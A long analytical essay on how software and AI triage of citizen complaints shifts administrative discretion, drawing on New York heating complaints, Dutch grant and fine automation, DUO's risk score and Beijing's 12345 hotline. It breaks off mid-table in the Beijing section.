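# Where discretion goes when AI triages citizen complaints and requests

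## What triage decides about a complaint

Complaint triage means sorting what citizens tell a public body by subject, responsible office and urgency before anyone acts on it. Clerks, telephone operators and inspectors used to do this as part of handling cases, and software now does a growing share of it. Amsterdam has used a trained model to sort reports about its streets and parks since 2018, according to Sinders's *People think in problems*, an article on a Google site. In 2025, Kansas City planned to have AI categorise and route requests to its 311 service, the non-emergency line that many American cities run, according to Axios's *Kansas City will start using AI to improve 311 services* (2025). The person or software that sorts complaints also determines which problems an official looks at this week and which ones wait.

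### One flat without heating

Suppose a Brooklyn tenant's radiators go cold in January. Between October and May, New York landlords must keep a flat at 68°F (20°C) by day whenever it is colder than 55°F outside, and at 62°F (about 17°C) at night. These limits appear in *Heat and Hot Water*, a guide in which the city's Department of Housing Preservation and Development (HPD) advises tenants to try the landlord first. If the landlord does nothing, the tenant can call 311 or use its website or app. Intake still begins with her decision to report the problem.

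Her complaint then needs a category. A phone operator can listen and pick one, but online, residents have usually picked their own. Since 2025, New York's 311 app has also had a tool that tries to match a resident's photo to a type of request, according to City & State's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It probably won't help her, because a cold radiator looks much like a warm one in a photo. Amsterdam residents used to choose from a long list and did not always choose well. Now they describe the problem in their own words and a model assigns the category, according to *Reports public space*, an entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. This moves the choice from residents to the officials who wrote the list and the staff whose past sorting trained the model.

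The category determines which office receives a complaint. A clerk reading the message could once send an unusual case to whoever seemed likely to take it. Now someone in the administration has matched categories to departments in advance, and the same match applies to every message. *AI Appeals Processor* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) reports that at one agency handling Russian-language appeals, an operator still confirms or corrects the type and destination of every appeal before it is sent on.

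Triage also decides how urgent a complaint is. HPD's inspectors carry an app whose algorithm picks each next stop based on the urgency of the open complaints and the inspector's location, according to the news site City Limits in *How NYC Closed Tens of Thousands of ‘No Heat’ Complaints* (2026). Inspectors with paper lists had some say over the order of their visits, but much of that say now belongs to the people who decided how to weigh urgency against distance. When several tenants in a building report no heat, HPD treats the first complaint as the primary one and the rest as duplicates.

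People still make most of the decisions when handling a complaint. HPD tries to reach the owner, may call the tenant to ask whether the heat is back, and attempts an inspection if the tenant says no or does not answer. The inspector can issue a violation only after measuring a temperature below the limit during the visit.

If HPD closes the primary complaint, it also closes every duplicate. During nine freezing days in January and February 2026, the city received more than 30,000 heat and hot-water complaints. HPD marked 58 per cent of them as duplicates and closed nearly 10,000 of those duplicates after a phone call to somebody in the building. It closed the complaints of Nicole Gallan, a tenant in Flatbush, this way after another tenant said the heat had returned. HPD came back after City Limits wrote about her, found that a broken radiator was keeping her bedroom below the legal minimum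 temperature, and issued two violations.

Housing inspectors had ways to drop cases long before there was an app. In *Rationing Services*, a chapter of his book on public employees, the political scientist Michael Lipsky describes how Boston inspectors could telephone when complainants were unlikely to be home, or arrive late for appointments. After three failures, they could drop the case. Inspectors had to do this one household at a time, whereas New York's duplicate rule covers a whole building.

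Feedback comes last, and the tenant may learn only that her complaint is closed. Cea Weaver, who directs the Mayor's Office to Protect Tenants, told City Limits that HPD closed one complaint as a duplicate four minutes after the tenant made it. She said the notices do not give a reason. Weaver also defended part of the procedure, because HPD may already have got the owner to turn the heat on, which the data do not always capture. In Amsterdam, staff have answered every report by hand, including the 25 to 30 per cent that need no further action. The city's AI Lab has explored automating those replies, according to the City of Amsterdam's *Actively providing relevant information to citizens reporting issues in public spaces*.

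### Discretion, and why overloaded offices ration

Somebody has discretion at each of these steps. The legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis, whom Silkenat quotes in a law-review article, wrote that an officer has discretion wherever the limits on the officer's power leave the officer "free to make a choice among possible courses of action". That definition doesn't require the officer to meet the citizen. Writing a category list is such a choice, and so is making a rule that lets one phone call close forty complaints.

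Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) is the standard account of officials who do meet citizens. Lipsky calls teachers, police officers, welfare workers and other frontline officials street-level bureaucrats. They keep wide discretion because their work is too complicated to script and the public wants them to respond to particular circumstances. They also have far more cases than they can treat individually, so they invent routines and shortcuts. Lipsky argues that these "effectively become the public policies they carry out". A city may promise to inspect every cold flat, but in practice the Boston tenant got a phone call while she was out.

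Free services have no price to hold demand down, so an agency that cannot serve everyone limits demand in other ways. Lipsky lists lost wages, waiting, withheld information and humiliation. His clearest case is the legal aid lawyer, who owes each poor client a full effort but would have no time for new clients if every client received it. An office with more messages than it has time for is in the same position, since reading one carefully means neglecting another. Lipsky was therefore pessimistic about reform. He expected that an agency that became more responsive at one point without more resources would ration more at another.

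Something similar happened with the Russian-language system. Average handling time fell from 22.5 minutes to 10.25 with the classifier's suggestion on screen, but rose to 18.6 minutes in a stress test with 100 simultaneous requests. The model still took under two seconds per appeal, but appeals queued for the five people who checked its suggestions.

Lipsky wrote in 1980 that society was not prepared to leave decisions about people to "machines and programmed formats". Triage software mostly leaves those decisions to people but takes over the rationing. According to an argument first developed for Dutch student grants and traffic fines, this moves discretion to system designers, the people who set categories, training data, thresholds and targets. Stephen Goldsmith, a former deputy mayor of New York, expects frontline staff to gain discretion. In Vital City's *Government AI, the Road to More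 Bureaucratic Discretion and Accountability*, he argues that AI can fetch the relevant data, do the paperwork and record who decided what, so that managers can safely allow more judgement. That may well be right for his examples, a health inspector in a pizzeria and a traffic engineer at a wide crossing, because both are already looking at the problem. But an inspector's wider discretion doesn't help a tenant whose complaint never reaches the inspector.

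### Three ways to sort a message

The oldest method is a set of keyword rules. A rule might assign any message containing "heat", "radiator" or "boiler" to "no heating". Such rules take a lot of work to write and maintain, and they miss messages that use other words, as Ross notes in *Text Classification* (2025), a lecture at the University of Edinburgh. "My children are sleeping in their coats" contains none of the three words. But anyone can read the rule and see why a message was misclassified.

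A trained model starts from past messages and the categories staff gave them. Amsterdam began with 300,000 old reports. Its software breaks each message into words and gives more weight to those more distinctive of that message, so "rubbish" counts for more than "the". Logistic regression, a statistical technique, then estimates which category best fits the words. If the model's certainty is below 40 per cent, the report goes to staff. The next round of training uses their corrections, so the model reproduces the staff's habits.

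Those habits can be odd, because officials bend categories to get work done. Lipsky describes American veterans' hospitals that could not treat outpatients unless they were about to be admitted, a category called "Pre-Bedcare." Few of the patients listed under it were ever admitted. Doctors seem to have used it to treat people who needed care but no bed. When the rules changed to allow outpatient treatment, Pre-Bedcare numbers in one hospital fell from 122 to 73 within five months. A model trained on the earlier records would have learned how doctors used the category in practice.

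The third method, zero-shot classification, needs no past labels. The designer writes an instruction that lists the categories and asks a language model to choose one. A model given only the category names would have read "Pre-Bedcare" literally. *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference* (2025) reproduces such an instruction, written in German, whose fourteen options include the bare abbreviation "geoWK" and "application of geoWK". A category's name may also not show what the category contains. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a set of scanned documents in sixteen categories, found that "budget" includes campaign contribution requests and check stubs.

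Language models are least accurate on leftover categories. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) tested how well they sort descriptions of attacks by type without being given examples. The best scored 0.95 on bombings, where 1 is perfect. On "Unknown", three models scored between 0.03 and 0.09, while models trained on labelled cases reached 0.61 and 0.65. Stronger language models have come out since, but they still need examples or a description, because "Unknown", or a city's "Other", means whatever staff have been putting there.

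A better model also does not fix a poorly designed list of categories. On the Russian-language appeals, individual operators matched an expert panel's labels 67 per cent of the time and the best model 82 per cent. The agency deployed a cheaper model that scored 78 per cent. Nearly half of its errors were confusions between "complaint" and "application", two types whose legal definitions overlap. For example, someone who reports a broken lift and asks for its repair has written both a complaint and an application, but the form allows only one type.

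### What a threshold settles

The same techniques can score urgency. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 heating complaints arrive in a day, and 100 come from homes where the cold endangers somebody. A model gives each complaint a score between 0 and 1, and inspectors first visit the homes whose complaints score above a threshold.

| Threshold | Flagged | Flagged and urgent | Urgent, not flagged | Precision | Recall |
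| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 50 | 40 | 60 | 40/50 = 80% | 40/100 = 40% |
| 0.4 | 200 | 90 | 10 | 90/200 = 45% | 90/100 = 90% |

Precision is the share of flagged messages that deserved the flag, and recall is the share of messages deserving a flag that received one. Both rows use the same model. At a threshold of 0.8, inspectors make ten wasted visits and sixty endangered households wait in the ordinary queue. At 0.4, only ten wait, but the city needs four times as many priority visits, and most of them go to people who could have waited. Which threshold is better depends on how many inspectors there are and how bad it is to miss someone, a judgment that can't be made from statistics. Whoever sets the threshold makes that judgment for all 1,000 tenants at once.

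Plain accuracy doesn't show this, because a system that flagged nothing would classify 900 of the 1,000 messages correctly, compared with 880 at the lower threshold. Published scores therefore often use F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R); Amsterdam reports an average F1 of 0.88 for its categories. F1 treats the two kinds of error as equally important, which an office dealing with frozen flats might not.

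Every such accuracy figure also depends on who judged the right answer. When operators in the Russian-language project later reviewed live classifications, they judged more than 95 per cent correct, compared with 78 per cent in the original test. The model had been retrained several times by then, but the operators could also see the category it had assigned, and Beskorovainyi warns against comparing the two numbers.

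### Where a preference drops out

The complaint process can fail to get the tenant heat in her bedroom at five points: she never files a complaint, no category fits it, it goes to the wrong office, it ranks too low for anyone to reach, or somebody closes it without a remedy.

Complaints that are never filed are the hardest to detect. Lipsky cites a survey in which barely 1 per cent of Detroit residents said they needed a lawyer for certain family matters, although about 40 per cent of legal aid clients had first come with domestic problems. He took this to mean that people voice needs when an office signals that it will help. Fear discourages complaints. New York landlords receive an automated call whenever a tenant in the building files, and many tenants complain anonymously because they fear retaliation. Some presumably don't complain at all, so a model trained on past complaints has no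 record of them.

When complaints fit no category, the size of "Other" at least gives some sign of it. San José, California, offered six types of request in 2020. "Other Issues" was the largest, with 175,109 of 537,636 requests over three years, according to Zhao's *Improving San José 311 Efficiency* (2024). Fifteen staff routed more than 50,000 of these a year by hand. In Amsterdam, a quarter of reports landed in "other" because, as the city's Tamas Erkelens told Sinders, "People think in problems and not in governmental categories."

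Staff usually pass on a message that reaches the wrong office. According to the Algorithm Register, this means handling takes "a little longer", but it is less clear how much longer, and for whom. Beskorovainyi did not test whether errors fell more heavily on some groups, regions or writing styles, but says such a pattern could cause unequal delays. Amsterdam has had an outside auditor examine outcomes for poorer areas and for residents who do not speak Dutch.

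A low rank can hold a message back even when the earlier steps went well. When Boston public housing used paper waiting lists, officials could call a favoured applicant out of turn. A computed ranking makes that harder, but it also removes the official who might have noticed that a low-scoring case was desperate.

The New York figures are starkest for complaints closed without a remedy, though they need care. Of the 30,000-odd complaints that HPD closed in the cold spell, 1,381 led to violations, and inspectors closed another 3,300 because they could not get into the flat or building. Many of the remaining tenants surely had their heat back, but the call made before closing a complaint often went to a neighbour. The neighbour's answer is decent evidence in a building with one boiler, but very weak evidence in newer buildings where each flat may have its own electric unit.

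Software can also amplify a preference by moving a message further or faster than the earlier arrangement would have. Speeding up every complaint by a day does not do this if the number of inspectors stays the same, because nobody moves ahead of anybody else. San José may be a better example. After analysing the text of its "Other Issues" requests, the city created new categories, including "Eviction Prevention". It creates a category only once enough people have raised the subject, so common problems benefit. The effect of repeated complaints is less clear. Tenants at one Bronx address called more than 150 times in nine days. Grouping can reduce that many calls to a single primary complaint, but Andrea Shapiro of the Metropolitan Council on Housing, a tenants' group, says calling repeatedly is what brings the inspector. Settling the question would require a comparison with similar buildings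 whose tenants called once.

Triage decides how much attention a complaint gets and how soon, not what the tenant is owed. The law already entitles her to 68 degrees, and no one at HPD has ruled otherwise. The harm from triage is usually delay or silence, which is hard to appeal because, unlike with a refused benefit or a fine, there is seldom a decision to appeal against. But delay can also keep her from enforcing her right to heat. Some landlords turn the heat on when they know an inspector is coming and off again afterwards. The violation depends on the temperature during the visit, so a tenant whose inspector comes too late may never be able to prove that her flat was cold.

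## Student grants and traffic fines in the Netherlands

The claim that software moves discretion to system designers comes from a study of two Dutch agencies. Both decide what a citizen gets or owes, which a complaints office seldom does. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), the Dutch public administration scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how one agency came to award student grants, and the other to collect traffic fines, with hardly anybody looking at individual cases. They started from Lipsky's frontline officials, who make policy case by case, and asked what happens when those officials disappear.

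### How officials lost the grant decision

The Netherlands began giving scholarships to gifted but poor young people early in the twentieth century. Officials at the State Student Grants Department decided whether an applicant was gifted enough and poor enough, and how much to pay. They had wide discretion because the education ministry regarded a grant more as a favour than as a right, and the main check on them was a superior's signature. If a student's parents ran a small shop and kept poor accounts, an official estimated their income. A girl could get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive at the office by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could afford to pay for an education. The officials also knew most of their students, and sometimes phoned to ask how they were getting on.

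The first computers arrived in the mid-1960s and only stored students' details and printed the officials' decisions. Printing decisions required templates, which required a fixed set of outcomes, which in turn required facts in a fixed form. Each automated step therefore forced the agency to standardise the step before it, and a growing number of applicants added to the pressure to standardise. By the early 1980s the computer proposed the decision, and the official was still formally responsible but in practice pressed a button to accept it.

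The Student Finance Act of 1986 set out in detail how to assess applications. Staff typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected. Around 1996 the agency reorganised again, partly because students were complaining and staff found the typing dull. Students began to enter their own data, and the agency linked its computers to those of the tax authorities and the municipalities. The remaining employees maintained the systems, answered questions or dealt with objections.

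### Speeding fines

Until 1990 speeding was a criminal matter in the Netherlands. A police officer who stopped a driver could write a ticket but often just gave a warning. If the driver did not pay, a prosecutor reviewed the case and could seek a higher or lower penalty or drop it. If the prosecutor went ahead, the case went to a judge. The officer, the prosecutor and the judge could all consider whether the driver had a reason for speeding, had done it before or had put anybody in danger.

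In 1990 the government moved traffic offences into administrative law and introduced a large information system. Now a camera photographs the number plate, police staff enter the data, and the Central Judicial Collection Agency (CJIB) issues the fine without any human intervention. Driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit costs a fixed amount, whatever the circumstances. Under the old system, a driver who could show convincingly that a road sign had been missing might get a lower fine, but Bovens and Zouridis report that the new law did not permit this. A driver can appeal to the prosecutor, who is then the first person to look at the case. At first the notice of the fine did not give the CJIB's telephone number.

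Legislation removed some of this discretion, alongside software. A fixed tariff removes the officer's and the prosecutor's leeway even if a clerk works out every fine by hand, and the 1986 Act did much the same for grants. Part of the discretion therefore went to the legislature, but two case histories are not enough to establish how large that part was. The effects of law and software are also hard to separate. Bovens and Zouridis argue that computers create pressure for more detailed law, which makes further automation easier.

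### Who holds the decisive choice

Bovens and Zouridis distinguish three stages, which differ in who makes the choice that settles a case.

| Stage | Who makes the decisive choice | Student grants | Traffic fines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Street-level bureaucracy | The official who handles the case | Before computers took over the assessment | Until 1990 |
| Screen-level bureaucracy | Mostly the software; officials enter data and may accept or reject the result | Complete by 1986 | From 1990 |
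| System-level bureaucracy | The people who design and link the systems; officials see a case only if the citizen objects | Emerging from about 1996 | Emerging by 2002 |

The line between the screen-level and system-level stages is unclear. After 1986 the computer decided on grants without input from officials, yet Bovens and Zouridis still call the agency screen-level in that period because people typed in the forms. Officials had stopped deciding on grants ten years before the label changed to system-level.

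Bovens and Zouridis saw a gain in this, because two students in the same position now get the same grant, regardless of what an official thinks of them or whether they arrived by car. They also cite a study by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, which found that decisions in comparable agencies became legally sounder when an expert system supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred where the system covered only part of a decision and officials relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis put this caveat in a footnote, but it may be the more important finding for complaints, because triage software usually covers only the first steps.

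They worried most about the designers, who turn a statute into a program by choosing definitions, settling vague terms and deciding which databases to connect. The designers of the grant system, for example, built in an interpretation of the rules on travel expenses that the administrative court did not accept. A designer who misreads a rule affects far more people than an official at a counter does, because the program applies the mistake to every student in the country. Politicians had approved the budgets and the changes in the law, but they never openly debated whether they wanted agencies of this kind.

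Bovens and Zouridis also worried about hard cases. A program can't consider a fact that the form has no place for, and this rigidity may make its decisions arbitrary, as favouritism once did. They proposed safeguards, including hardship clauses and public access to the decision rules.

### The revision of 2020

Eighteen years later, Zouridis and Bovens returned to the subject with Marlies van Eck, a legal scholar. In *Automated Discretion* (2020), they kept the central claim but found that the designers had changed.

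Agencies had begun to use each other's data and decisions. When a Dutch child is born, the municipality registers the birth and passes the data to the Social Insurance Bank, whose computer prepares an application for child benefit. In 2014 the computer decided 77 per cent of these cases itself. The result then goes to another agency, whose computers start preparing a means-tested supplement. The tax computer settles about 90 per cent of 11 million returns a year, and the income it establishes goes into a national database that other agencies use.

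A mistake can pass down such a chain, and some of the systems could only attach a note to a wrong entry, not delete it. In both agencies, the programs had grown over so many years that even the IT experts could not isolate the decision rules. Discretion had moved to the designers in the sense that their choices still governed the outcome, but nobody at either agency could have said exactly what all those choices were.

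The second change was in how agencies build software. After several large government IT projects had failed, the CJIB kept a small group of developers in a separate building near its main operations and let them think up improvements. Management had to approve each one, but Zouridis and colleagues write that in practice the developers steered much of the work.

Data analysts were the third group. They look for patterns in the data rather than write the decision rules, for instance to tell the CJIB which debts are worth a debt collector's time. Such patterns can also determine which cases reach a person. Fraud-risk rules selected about a tenth of tax returns for officials to check by hand, and the tax administration planned to replace those rules with data analysis. The officials kept their discretion over the returns they checked, but they no longer chose which ones to check. This is much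 closer to complaint triage than the original grant system was.

Zouridis and colleagues concede to critics that formal authority has not moved, since a minister or senior manager must still approve what designers propose. They also concede that officials keep some influence when they enter cases into the system, because they can choose how to describe them. Zouridis and colleagues cite Frank Jorna and Pieter Wagenaar, who found that operational staff still had freedom of choice and that IT had concealed it. If so, some of the discretion that appears to have moved to designers is still with frontline officials, and managers no longer see them using it.

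### A risk score for students

The 2020 chapter also says that the prejudices of individual officials no longer play a role in allocating benefits. At that time the Executive Agency for Education (DUO), which succeeded the grant agency, was using a risk score that the government later found to be indirectly discriminatory.

Students living away from their parents were entitled to a larger grant, and DUO wanted to catch those who only claimed to have moved out. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes how DUO's algorithm gave students a risk score from 0 to 180 based on their type of education, age and distance from their parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those living close to their parents scored higher. DUO's analysts then followed instructions on whom to investigate. Between 2012 and 2023 the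 algorithm scored more than 350,000 students.

Holstege and colleagues grouped similar students without knowing their origins, then compared the groups with official statistics. In the 2014 data, the algorithm rated half of one group as high risk, and an estimated 41 per cent of that group had a non-European migration background. It rated 3 per cent of the least-flagged group as high risk, and an estimated 10 per cent of that group had such a background. The researchers had migration data only in aggregate, so these shares are estimates, but they match an earlier audit. The minister accepted in 2024 that the checks had discriminated indirectly.

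This could happen without anyone being prejudiced at the moment of scoring. The program applied the same three criteria to everyone, the uniformity that Bovens and Zouridis had welcomed. But the criteria may have come from the frontline. DutchNews.nl (2024) reported that DUO had trained the algorithm using the "experience" of its investigators. If so, the designers had applied to every student with this grant a rule of thumb that investigators might have applied unevenly. According to PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024), DUO never evaluated how the algorithm was working.

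Officials visited almost 27,000 students at home and accused almost 10,000 of fraud, so their judgement still mattered a great deal after the selection. The government has since apologised and announced €61 million in compensation. According to Erasmus Magazine's *DUO must re-examine the processing of personal data*, it has also cancelled all penalties and repayment demands over student finance fraud. DUO now picks students for home visits at random, without individual profiles, though the education minister told parliament that it was developing a new selection model.

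### Does the frontline lose what designers gain?

The Dutch cases suggest that discretion moves from officials to system designers. Buffat (2015), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government*, reviewed the small literature on technology and frontline discretion and found two opposed positions. According to the curtailment thesis, technology reduces or abolishes this discretion. According to the enablement thesis, it gives frontline workers and citizens more resources, such as time or information. On the second view, an official who no longer has to calculate grants might have time for the students who do not fit the rules.

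De Boer and Raaphorst (2021), in *Automation and discretion*, surveyed inspectors at the Netherlands Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority, who visit places such as restaurants, farms and slaughterhouses. The agency was introducing INSPECT, a system that generated a verdict, which could include a fine, from the observations inspectors entered. Inspectors needed a supervisor's permission to depart from the verdict. Of the 549 inspectors in the final sample, 82 used INSPECT.

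De Boer and Raaphorst found that inspectors who used INSPECT felt they had slightly less discretion and were slightly stricter about rules. The researchers had expected automation to make inspectors stricter and less attentive to circumstances by making them feel they had less discretion, but this feeling did not explain the strictness. INSPECT users were also no less inclined to explain rules or weigh circumstances, and they took more account of the views of colleagues and others, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

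The results only weakly support curtailment. Using INSPECT accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in felt discretion. If there were no real relationship, a result at least this strong would still occur about 7 per cent of the time, which is above the usual 5 per cent threshold. The survey was conducted only once, so inspectors who used INSPECT may have differed from those who didn't before the software arrived. It also measured felt discretion with a single statement, that working with the agency's enforcement policy "feels like a harness in which I cannot easily move", and that policy applied to inspectors with and without the software.

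The survey asked only inspectors, so it could not have found a shift in discretion to designers. INSPECT formally moved a choice away from inspectors, partly to whoever wrote the rules behind the verdicts and partly to the supervisor who could permit an exception. An inspector who would have reached the same verdict anyway might not feel any loss.

Stephen Goldsmith, the former deputy mayor who expects AI to widen frontline judgement, gives supervisors a larger place in a paper written with the urban planning scholar Juncheng Yang. In *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, Goldsmith and Yang (2026) argue that AI redistributes discretion across levels of an organisation and between officials and citizens. In two Swedish municipalities, software took over routine steps in social assistance. Caseworkers still handled the exceptions, and they gained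 a say in the design by helping to adjust the rules when the software misclassified applications. In Brazil, environmental police officers lost some of their discretion to commanders, who could follow patrols in real time. The officers also began to favour what the dashboard counted, such as the number of patrols, over their own reading of a situation.

This account is more accurate than one in which discretion moves straight from counter staff to programmers. It is weaker as evidence, because Goldsmith and Yang chose their main examples to illustrate automation that supported human discretion, and we can't infer from them how often that happens. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) treats the redistribution of discretion as the broad consensus in the field, and adds that researchers have studied the spread of AI far more than how its effects depend on the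 institution using it.

### How much of this applies to complaints

Bovens and Zouridis limited their claim to large agencies that decide thousands of similar cases under detailed law. Such law has an if/then form, so that a student who meets certain conditions gets a set grant. Laws that only list the interests an official must weigh are much harder to program. The law on a complaint may have an if/then form where it defines what the citizen is owed, as New York's 68-degree heating rule does, but it seldom determines which of two cold flats an inspector should visit first.

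A designer who ranks complaints is therefore making up a rule rather than translating one into code. This gives the designer more discretion than the designers of the grant system had, and makes mistakes harder to establish. The administrative court could reject the interpretation of the travel rules built into the program because there was a statute to compare it with. There is usually no such text for a ranking that puts heating before damp. Without one, applying the ranking uniformly also brings less benefit, because it prevents favouritism but does not make the ranking right.

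Scarcity is the other large difference. Once the program is running, one more grant decision takes almost no extra work, and one student's grant does not delay another's. Zouridis and colleagues say that discretion in system-level agencies no longer comes from scarcity. In a complaints office it still does, because inspectors can only be in one place at a time. The closest equivalent at the grant agency is its home visits, roughly one for every thirteen students scored. The law defined who qualified for the larger grant but not whom to check first, so the designers chose three criteria for this, which went uncorrected for more than ten years.

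The claim therefore applies to ranking too, and DUO's score is a better guide to ranking than the original grant system. But the harm came to light in a way that may not work for complaints. Students accused of fraud hired lawyers, and the broadcaster NOS and the news site Investico asked 32 of those lawyers about their cases. Of 376 cases, 97 per cent involved students with ethnic minority roots. The cases were not a random sample, but they were enough to start an investigation. Tenants whose complaints a model ranks too low have no accusation to take to a lawyer. DUO's remedy, random selection, does not transfer easily either. It is a fair way to check for fraud, but a city that visited cold homes in random order would leave some of the most endangered households until last.

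Complaints also differ in who made the choice before the software did. Enschede, a city in the east of the Netherlands, has adopted Amsterdam's classifier, according to the Algorithm Register, and there too residents used to pick the category. The choice has therefore moved from residents, not officials, and partly to designers in another city. Enschede's staff still correct the model, so they keep an influence that the grant officials lost. Officials in the department that receives a report presumably still decide which broken street lamp to mend first.

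## Beijing's 12345 hotline

Before 2019, officials in Beijing could often avoid dealing with a complaint. In the summer of 2017, a resident repeatedly phoned the city's 12345 hotline about a blocked storm drain that was flooding her neighbourhood. The Urban Management Bureau and the local street office each argued that the drain was the other's job, and nobody came for more than two weeks, until her story spread on social media. In 2018 a pothole on a busy road stayed open for nearly two months while operators sent the complaint to one office after another. In *From Buck-Passing to Rapid Response*, Li, Zeng and Liu (2026) trace both cases to how the city divides its work. Bureaus cover a subject, such as planning, while street offices and town governments cover an area, so most complaints could fall to at least two offices. Whoever acted first might get stuck with the problem, so "the best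 way was to prove it wasn't your job," as one official told them.

From 2016, street offices and towns could "blow the whistle" on a problem, and higher departments had to respond. In 2019 the city gave residents the same power, in a reform called Jiesu Jiban, roughly "respond to requests as soon as they arrive". American 311 services were the model, according to Habich-Sobiegalla, Zheng and Pluemmer, in *Temporal governance and accountability costs of Beijing’s digital citizen request system* (2024). Residents can phone, use a website or write through the messaging app WeChat. In 2025 the hotline received 25.8 million requests, according to the annual data report of the Beijing Municipal Government Services and Data Administration Bureau, *北京12345市民服务热线2025年度数据分析报告* (2026). Beijing has about 22 million people, but many callers live elsewhere and are complaining about ticketing and travel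 companies registered in the capital.

### One complaint, from call to callback

Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues follow one complaint through the system, changing the names, dates and places but keeping the intervals between the steps. At 10.02 on 2 November 2021, a Mr Wang phoned to report rubbish dumped at a factory gate. The operator logged his district and whether he was calling for himself or for a company. The system can also draw on linked databases of residents, which show whether a household complains often and whether the caller belongs to a "special population", such as people with drug or mental health problems. The researchers do not report whether this information changes how staff treat a request. If a caller accuses local officials, the operator can withhold the caller's personal details from the district. In Mr Wang's case, the lower offices saw only his surname and phone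 number, though officials could find out more.

The operator picked a category from a fixed list, and the software displayed the rules that applied, including the city's regulation on household waste. The operator then described the problem and chose tags. Some, such as "prioritize", set the urgency. Others link a request to political slogans, in this case the "seven guarantees" of public welfare and the "five qualities" of city life, so that the city can later count the cleared rubbish as progress towards them.

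The request went to the district government, which passed it to the town. It appeared on the town's screens at 10.07, and somebody accepted it at 10.11, nine minutes after the call. Officials hurry to accept requests because the time they take counts in their evaluation. Town staff inspected the site the next day. Village representatives then cleared the rubbish and began to watch the spot more closely.

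The officials also had to prove that Mr Wang was satisfied. Somebody phoned him with the result and recorded the call. He said he was satisfied 1 minute 36 seconds into the recording, and very satisfied five seconds later. The recording went into the system with these times in the file name, and a hotline employee checked it against the town's report. Another employee then phoned Mr Wang and, using a script that the software had generated, asked whether the department had contacted him, whether it had solved the problem and how satisfied he was.

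Most of these steps documented the work for somebody higher up, and only two, the inspection and the clearing, dealt with the rubbish. The case was easy because anyone could see the problem and nobody disputed the remedy. The hotline's own agency supplied the screenshots behind the account, so it probably didn't choose a case that had gone badly.

### What the city decides before anyone calls

Every request is a consultation, a complaint, a suggestion or an emergency. The operator then places it in one of 41 subject areas, which divide into 435 narrower categories and again into 2,245. The city has matched these categories to departments in advance. A 2021 municipal regulation requires the department that first receives a request to see it through and coordinate any others involved. Some of the officials whom Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues interviewed said this "first responder" rule conflicts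 with administrative law.

The software or the operator also sets the urgency, following a scheme written by the hotline centre.

| Type of request | Time allowed |
| --- | --- |
| "Sudden, collective, and extreme" events | Two hours to send people, resolve the matter and report |
| Water, electricity, gas and heating | 24 hours |
| Most other requests | 7 days |
| Problems that need several departments | 15 days, or up to 30 for complex ones |

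A Beijing tenant's complaint about a cold radiator therefore gets a 24-hour deadline because of its category, however cold the flat is, and nobody needs to compare it with a neighbour's complaint. But an equally dangerous problem in another category gets seven days, unless the operator or the software treats it as an emergency.

The city enforces the scheme through rankings. Each month the hotline centre phones randomly selected complainants and asks whether the government responded, whether it solved the problem and whether they are satisfied (Zhang, Zhai and Li 2023, *Performance ranking, span of control, and grassroots government responsiveness*). The centre combines the response, resolution and satisfaction rates into a score and ranks every street and town, of which there were 333 in 2019 and 343 more recently. The city's party secretary names the ten best and the ten worst each month.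 In one week, the leader of a low-ranked street had to explain himself six times to district officials, including the district's party secretary, its governor and its disciplinary inspectors. A hotline employee told Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues that only a few decimal points separate the scores, so even a place in the top 100 is hard to keep.

The city also chooses the weights in the score. During the pandemic it counted a timely response as 40 per cent of the score for pandemic-related requests and 20 per cent for all others. The caller's satisfaction counted for only 20 per cent of the pandemic score. Suppose a street responds to everything on time but solves half of the problems and satisfies half of the callers. It scores 40 + 0.6 × 50 = 70 for pandemic requests and 20 + 0.8 × 50 = 60 for ordinary ones. By changing these weights, the city could change what hundreds of offices did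 first. Once it dropped the pandemic label, offices went back to handling those requests more slowly.

A second ranking goes to the city's party committee every day and lists the ten streets and towns with the most requests. On 23 February 2019 the top town had 29 requests, and the previous day's leader had fallen to sixth with 21. The list uses raw counts, so a populous town is more likely to appear on it however well its officials work. An official from one town on such a list said the town's party secretary had to attend meetings with the district and city departments that manage officials' careers, and with the disciplinary commission.

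The city also uses the requests to choose problems to work on before people complain. It began in 2021 with 12 themes covering 27 problems. For street lamps, it drew up a decision tree that starts from "street lamps that do not work" and "streets without lamps" and sets out what each department must do until the lamps work. In 2025 the city chose 13 problems, which accounted for 823,000 of the requests it sent to offices. More than half of those requests concerned online shopping platforms. This method favours problems that many people report, so a rare problem is unlikely to be chosen even if it is severe.

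### Can an office refuse a request?

Two studies based on interviews disagree about how much room officials still have when a request reaches them.

| | Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | 42 interviewees, 2018 to 2023, and internal documents | 42 interviews, and over 60 hours of observation from 2018 to 2022 |
| Interviewees | Officials from the city, three districts and 15 streets and towns | 37 officials and community workers, and five hotline managers and staff |
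| Access | Zheng, of the Central Party School, did the interviews; the hotline's agency supplied screenshots | Insiders through an institution they do not name; officials invited them to meetings |
| Backing | The hotline's agency commissioned the project; Zheng also had city research money | A grant from the National Natural Science Foundation of China |
| Who receives a request | Units negotiate to have it moved | The software decides, and officials cannot debate it |

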